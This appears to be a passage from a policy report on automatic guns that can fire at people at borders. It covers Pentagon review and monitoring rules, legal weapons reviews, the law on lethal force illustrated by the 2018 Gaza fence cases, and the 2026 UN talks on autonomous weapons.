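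### Supervision in service

The Army can keep collecting evidence about a weapon after fielding it. It could run the automatic gun for a year with the software only recommending shots and an operator deciding whether to fire. If twenty guns each detected ten people a day, the Army could record 73,000 approaches in real weather and terrain. If the software never wrongly recommended a shot, the upper limit on its failure rate would be near 1 in 24,000, provided the approaches were independent. Somebody other than the operator would have to check the recordings, because an operator with automation bias might approve a wrong recommendation, which would then be logged as correct.

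The directive calls for monitoring that can detect changes in a weapon's surroundings, its data and the way soldiers use it. The services must certify that operators are properly trained, and must review the training periodically. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Practice seems to lag behind policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample out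 of more than 300, not all of them weapons and some at an early stage. But designers have to build the logs in from the beginning, so even on an early project somebody ought to know whether the system will be monitored.

Good monitoring can catch a fault before anyone dies. Suppose the operators of the operator-fired gun normally reject 10 of 500 alerts a month because the "armed" person is unarmed, but reject 30 in the month after a software update. Such a jump would almost never happen by chance, so the supervisor should restore the old software and find out what changed. The supervisor should also investigate a fall to zero, because it may mean the operators have stopped checking.

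The Senate bill would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be valuable for border guns because many posts may run the same software, so a near miss at one could reveal a fault that affects them all. The directive sets no deadline for reporting an incident and names nobody who must suspend a weapon after a wrongful shooting. A force could settle these matters in advance. For example, it could require that if one gun wrongly selects a person as a target, automatic fire stops at every gun with the same software until investigators from outside the unit have found the cause. Operators could still fire the guns themselves. A commander who expects an attack would still resist the suspension, so the rule should exist before an incident occurs.

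The Senate bill gives a large role to the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Another section of the bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would then help judge whether the systems it was created to field were ready. It may not be created, because congressional support for such a command looked weak in early December, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports.

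### Legal reviews and Britain's rules

In a legal weapons review, government lawyers examine whether a new weapon would break international law in its expected use. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its members to carry out these reviews. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Pentagon policy requires the reviews. An autonomous weapon that goes through senior review needs a preliminary legal review before development and a second legal review before fielding.

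States rarely publish these reviews. The reviews concern the weapon in general, so a favourable one does not make every later shot lawful. For a gun that selects human targets, the lawyers depend heavily on the test results, because they need to know how often it mistakes civilians for fighters before they can judge whether it will attack them.

The counter-drone gun will probably get a faster review. ExecutiveGov reports that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of September 2026, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials should grant interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected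 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Much of this is reasonable, since a trigger that has already been tested doesn't need to be tested again. But a gun that recognised drones over a desert may not recognise them in fog above a forest, so approving officials ought to treat a change of environment like this as a material change.

The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on AI as requiring "appropriate human oversight", and its wider policy as requiring "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". In practice, "context-appropriate" gives British officials about as much discretion as "appropriate" gives American ones, though "control" sounds stronger than the Pentagon's "judgment". Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for deleting "control" from several places in its directive in 2023. A firmer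 difference is that Britain, unlike the United States, belongs to the 1977 treaty, so it is obliged to other states to conduct legal reviews and cannot drop them by changing a policy.

### A rule that its author can waive

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not prohibit any autonomous weapon outright. It also does not bind the CIA or border agencies, and the Pentagon can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet required that review.

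Only the deputy secretary of defence can grant the waiver, and it covers only the senior review and its checklists. The testing requirements and the legal review are in other parts of the directive and still apply. However, the urgency that justifies a waiver will probably shorten the tests too.

Defenders also point to the directive's effect inside the Pentagon. The former official in War on the Rocks writes that many people there believed the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, so it may have restrained developers more than its text required. He adds that the directive gives developers explicit criteria to meet. In The Spokesman-Review, Horowitz says that, under Pentagon policy, the last point of human responsibility may change, "but human responsibility never goes away".

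That may be true inside the chain of command, but outsiders can do little to check. The lack of reviews before 2019 could mean that the Pentagon was developing no weapon that needed one, or that officials applied the exemptions broadly. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking anyone else, as Trump's 90-day order shows. If Congress put the procedure into law, only Congress could remove it. Congress could also extend the procedure to CBP, but the Senate committee's provisions apply only to the Pentagon.

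## The law on firing at people at a border, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Although the Pentagon can waive parts of its own directive, no army can waive the international law on killing people. Two bodies of law can apply when a soldier or a machine fires at someone near a border fence, and shooting the same person can be lawful under one and unlawful under the other.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs combat. An army may attack enemy fighters because of their status, even if they threaten nobody at that moment. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The army must spare anyone who is surrendering or helpless, and may not attack if the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain.

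The rules for policing come mainly from human rights law and apply regardless of a person's status. Officers may use lethal force only as a last resort, when somebody is about to kill or seriously injure another person.

In peacetime, only the policing rules apply at a border. In an armed conflict, both the policing rules and the rules on combat can apply, because soldiers also run checkpoints and control crowds. Korea is a harder case because the 1953 armistice stopped the fighting but no peace treaty followed.

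| Person at the fence | Under the combat rules | Under the policing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier walking past, rifle on his back | Soldiers may shoot him | They may not, unless he is about to endanger someone |
| The same soldier with his hands raised | They may not | They may not |
| Civilian planting a bomb for an armed group | They may shoot him while he does it | Only if nothing milder can stop an imminent danger |
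| Smuggler carrying rifles to sell to criminals | They may not, since he takes no part in the fighting | They may not, unless he threatens someone |
| Farmer with a spade in a closed zone | They may not | They may not |

Whoever decides to fire therefore needs different facts under each set of rules. In combat, they must know whether the man is a fighter, whether he is surrendering, and who is near him. In policing, they must know what the man is about to do, how soon, and whether a warning or a patrol could stop him.

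The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry on the protests* (2019) treats a threat as imminent when the attacker has no preparations left to make and is close enough to succeed, so that the attack is seconds rather than hours away. A man with a knife 300 metres from the nearest soldier is not an imminent threat, because he would need 75 seconds to get there even at a run, but a man aiming a rifle from the same spot is. At that distance, whether someone counts as an imminent threat under the policing rules depends almost entirely on whether he has a gun and what he is doing with it.

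A sensor can measure a person's distance and speed, and may detect a rifle, but it cannot establish which legal rules apply. Which rules apply can change within minutes if a protest turns into an attack.

### The 2018 ruling on the Gaza fence

The best-known court case on firing at people at a border concerned human snipers. On 30 March 2018, tens of thousands of Palestinians began a series of protests near the Gaza fence. Some threw stones, burned tyres or cut the barbed wire, and Israeli soldiers fired live ammunition.

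In *Yesh Din and others v. Israel Defense Forces Chief of Staff* (2018), six human rights organisations asked Israel's Supreme Court to forbid live fire at protesters who were not endangering anyone's life. They argued that the protests were civilian events under the policing rules, and that the army's orders let soldiers shoot "central inciters" who posed no imminent danger.

The state replied that Hamas had organised the protests as part of its armed conflict with Israel and used them as cover for attacks. It still accepted that the policing rules applied to the crowd by default, but it applied the combat rules to people it had reason to think were taking part in hostilities, such as a man holding an explosive device. For everyone else, soldiers had to start with warnings and non-lethal means. If the danger remained, they could fire at the legs of a central rioter or inciter as a last resort.

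The state also told the court that its orders did not permit live fire at a person merely for being in the buffer zone or near the fence. That position differs greatly from a senior official's statement, when the remotely fired guns were new, that nobody had any business approaching the fence.

The three judges unanimously rejected the petitions on 24 May. Deputy President Melcer wrote that soldiers may in principle use potentially lethal force to disperse a mass riot that puts lives in actual and imminent danger, if the force is necessary and proportionate. The layout of the border strongly supported the state's case, because the barbed wire lay only 20 to 80 metres in front of a fence about as high as a person, a distance a runner covers in 5 to 20 seconds. Some Israeli towns were a few hundred metres beyond the fence. President Hayut added that soldiers could not arrest people on the Gaza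 side, so they lacked the usual police tools.

The ruling was narrower than the outcome suggests. The judges never saw the army's orders, which were secret. The petitioners refused to let the army explain them to the judges in private, and the judges then presumed that the army had acted lawfully. They left individual shootings to the army's investigators. Hayut also wrote that the state's references did not establish a basis in international law for the category of "central inciter". The Israel Democracy Institute's *Supreme Court Dismisses a Petition Against Gaza Rules of Engagement* calls the court's position on some of the international law issues "less than clear".

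### The UN inquiry's answer

A commission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council investigated all 189 deaths at the protest sites between 30 March and the end of 2018. Live ammunition caused 183 of them. The commission found reasonable grounds to believe that soldiers had used live fire unlawfully in every case but two. In one, somebody had fired a rifle towards Israel from beside a crowd. In the other, a 17-year-old had crossed the fence, and witnesses disagreed about whether he threatened a soldier.

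The dead included a man who had lost both legs in an earlier airstrike. A sniper shot him in the chest as he sat in his wheelchair about 300 metres from the fence.

The commission and the court differed less on the law than in their verdicts. Both started from the policing rules for most of the crowd, but they disagreed about whether the danger from a crowd can justify shooting one person in it. The court's principle might allow soldiers to fire at the legs of a man 150 metres from the fence who was urging others to break through, if the crowd as a whole was about to endanger lives. The commission's principle would forbid this because the man himself was not about to hurt anybody. The commission held that international law has no category of "main inciters", and that the label had weakened the requirement of an imminent threat.

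They also disagreed about members of armed groups, who made up at least 29 of the dead. The commission acknowledged that lawyers differ on whether an army may attack such people at any time, but concluded that membership alone was not enough to justify attacking someone at these protests.

The commission found that of the 183 people killed by live ammunition, 171 had been hit in the head, neck or torso, and 12 in the legs. Soldiers may have taken some of the 171 for attackers, and some shots may have missed their mark. But it is hard to believe that nearly all of these deaths came from the orders the state described, which were to aim at the legs. The other 12 deaths show that a shot to the legs can also kill.

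The commission is a better source than the court on what happened at the fence, because it examined individual shootings, which the court did not do. The commission's account has gaps, because Israel refused to cooperate and the commission had no access to Israeli intelligence. Israel rejected the findings altogether, and The National reports that its acting foreign minister called them the "theatre of the absurd". According to the commission, Israel had opened criminal investigations into only five cases by early 2019.

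Trained snipers with telescopic sights fired these shots, so each one had a human in the loop. If the commission is right, human command did not make the shots lawful. A networked system would add the risk that software could label a man's track "central inciter" at noon and an operator could act on the label at three o'clock, when the man is walking home. The policing rules require somebody to judge the danger again at the moment of firing.

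### Automatic fire in a closed zone

Some lawyers and campaigners argue that no army may let a gun fire at people by itself, because a machine cannot tell who is a civilian or weigh harm against military gain. Others think automatic fire is lawful where nobody expects civilians, as Velez-Green argued about the DMZ.

The case for allowing it is that the law does not demand certainty. A commander must act on what he can reasonably know, and if an army has fenced a strip, put up signs and moved the residents out, anyone who enters during a war is probably a fighter. The objection about proportion is also much weaker there, since with no bystanders there is little civilian harm to weigh. Human soldiers also shoot the wrong people, as the figures from Gaza suggest.

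The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, doubts that such places exist. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Its concern covers wounded and surrendering fighters as well as civilians, so it would still apply in a zone without civilians.

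Maya Brehm, a lawyer, examined weapons that guard boundaries in *Defending the Boundary*, a 2017 briefing for the Geneva Academy. She concluded that human rights law allows automatic force against people only in exceptional circumstances, because officials have to justify each use of force against a person by that person's situation. For combat, she recommended that humans limit the area and duration of each attack so that they can notice when circumstances change and adjust.

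A closed zone keeps out people who know about it and have a choice, but not a child, a drunk or somebody fleeing across it at night. Suppose that 1,000 civilians a year would wander into a strip if it were open, and that signs and fences stop 990 of them. If two armed infiltrators also enter that year, ten of the twelve people who enter are civilians, even though the closure stops 99% of civilians. If 1,000 soldiers crossed the same strip on the first day of an invasion, ten civilians would be only about 1% of the total. Whether it is reasonable to presume that everyone in the zone is a fighter therefore depends much more on the circumstances that day than on the location.

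Even on the day of the invasion, a commander who knows that civilians may be in the strip has to take them into account and cannot rely on the signs alone.

A civilian who flees across a border is never a lawful target. Under the combat rules, a defecting soldier remains a lawful target until he clearly shows that he wants to surrender, after which nobody may attack him. Brehm (2019) adds in *Targeting people* that armies may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, and that attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets.

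A defector has good reason to stay hidden until he is across, because soldiers on his own side may shoot him. The man who swam to South Korea in 2021 came ashore much as a commando might. A thermal camera does not show the colour of a white cloth that a soldier waves to surrender. Software that recognises raised arms would help him only if he had both hands free and knew that he was in view of a gun.

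The argument for automatic fire is weakest on Brehm's duty to verify. How much checking is feasible depends on the time and people available. An operator usually has time to check a single walker, so an army could hardly justify skipping the check. In a mass attack, checking may be impossible, which would give an army a stronger case for automatic fire. It would still need to give people some way to surrender and have somebody switch the gun off when the attack ended.

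The second view may hold briefly during open fighting, in a strip that the army has actually emptied. It does not hold for a gun left on automatic along a quiet fence. Under the policing rules the zone hardly matters, because walking past a sign does not threaten anyone's life. Israel itself told its Supreme Court that soldiers may not shoot a man merely for being in the buffer zone. If soldiers who can see him may not do so, an army cannot properly program a gun to do it.

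### What states agreed in September 2026

None of these rules mentions autonomous weapons. For more than a decade, diplomats have discussed whether to add rules that do under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal.

A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on a draft for three years. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 states had agreed on the basic elements. The elements are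 not binding, and states deliberately left open whether they would become a treaty.

In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, in den Bosch explains that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of". He says the group considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. A border gun like the Super aEgis II would therefore count as autonomous even if its owner always kept it in manual mode. The Pentagon's directive is less clear on this point. It is unclear whether the group's definition covers a gun that would need only a software update to fire by itself.

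In den Bosch also explained that the definition covers a weapon if the system chooses its targets from a general class, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked a specific group of targets. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

The text is weaker on what human control requires. The elements call for human judgement and control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, records Italy's delegate saying that people may exercise these directly or indirectly. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control. A commander who switches on a gun at dusk could claim to control it indirectly until dawn.

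Several states had wanted more. In August the ICRC had urged them to keep the draft's detailed measures on human control. In September Panama regretted gaps in the guidance on applying such control in practice, and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed other subjects missing from the text, including legal reviews of modified systems. The lack of such reviews is a serious omission for a border gun whose maker updates its software every month.

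The elements also concern only the law that applies in armed conflict, while most people who approach a border fence do so in peacetime. A border police force that bought an automatic gun could argue that the text did not apply to it.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed clause would ban, in all circumstances, the development and use of systems that are designed or used "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The comparison is apt because a gun that shoots whoever enters a strip of land serves much the same purpose as a minefield, with a longer range and better sensors.

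One of the ICRC's reasons applies fairly directly to borders. It warns that if armies develop such weapons, police and other security forces may use them too, which would probably violate the rule that force is a last resort. The words "in all circumstances" seem meant to cover such use, though a treaty under the CCW might still need a wider scope to do so.

A second clause would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but it had been dropped by July 2026. The limit would rule out automatic fire at ordinary trucks and motorcycles, which the attackers used on 7 October 2023, because these vehicles are military targets only while fighters use them. A gun could still fire automatically at a military attack drone, but it is doubtful that it could fire at a smuggler's shop-bought drone.

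Under the ban, an army facing a mass assault could not switch its guns to automatic fire at infantry, even in an emptied strip where that might be lawful today. The ICRC accepts this disadvantage to defenders because it expects such weapons to spread and owners to misuse them. Its argument is strongest for guns with several modes, because outsiders can hardly tell which mode a gun is in. Inspectors could also check a ban on the automatic mode more easily than a rule that permits it only in an invasion.

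### Where the main states stand

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could bring big humanitarian advantages. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Under that approach, a border force could decide that a nightly order was enough human control.

ThePrint reported in March that the United States also opposes a new binding instrument and considers existing law sufficient. In September its delegate praised the new definition and the passages on human judgement, and asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. If American officials described in such an exchange how they had approved a particular gun, outsiders would learn more than the Pentagon has disclosed so far.

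South Korea stressed that the talks should stay within the CCW and include all major military powers. It did not say in that statement whether new rules should be binding. Israel opposed binding commitments in November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

| Proposal | Gun that only an operator can fire | Gun that can also fire at people by itself |
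|---|---|---|
| No new binding rules (Russia, United States, Israel) | Every shot must be lawful | The same, with the owner largely deciding how much human control is enough |
| Elements agreed in September, not binding | Outside the definition | Inside it, even in manual mode, but perhaps with only indirect human control |
| Red Cross ban | Unaffected | Prohibited |

### The November review conference

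The member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. The effect on border guns would have depended on whether the negotiators adopted something like the Red Cross ban. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia's objections over procedure had forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week, according to The News International.

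The compromise came early on 21 November, after a night of talks. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that in October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

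Both have a point. The group must now produce an instrument, whereas its earlier task was to formulate elements without deciding what they were for. But the states that refused a treaty in November can refuse one again in 2028, and until then an army that wants to put an automatic gun on its border faces no new international rule.

Governments frustrated with the CCW talks could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. They did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, after talks under the CCW had produced only partial limits. Most of the world's states joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea did not. The same four countries might also stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, although it could still bind smaller states that buy such guns or let allies station them on their soil.
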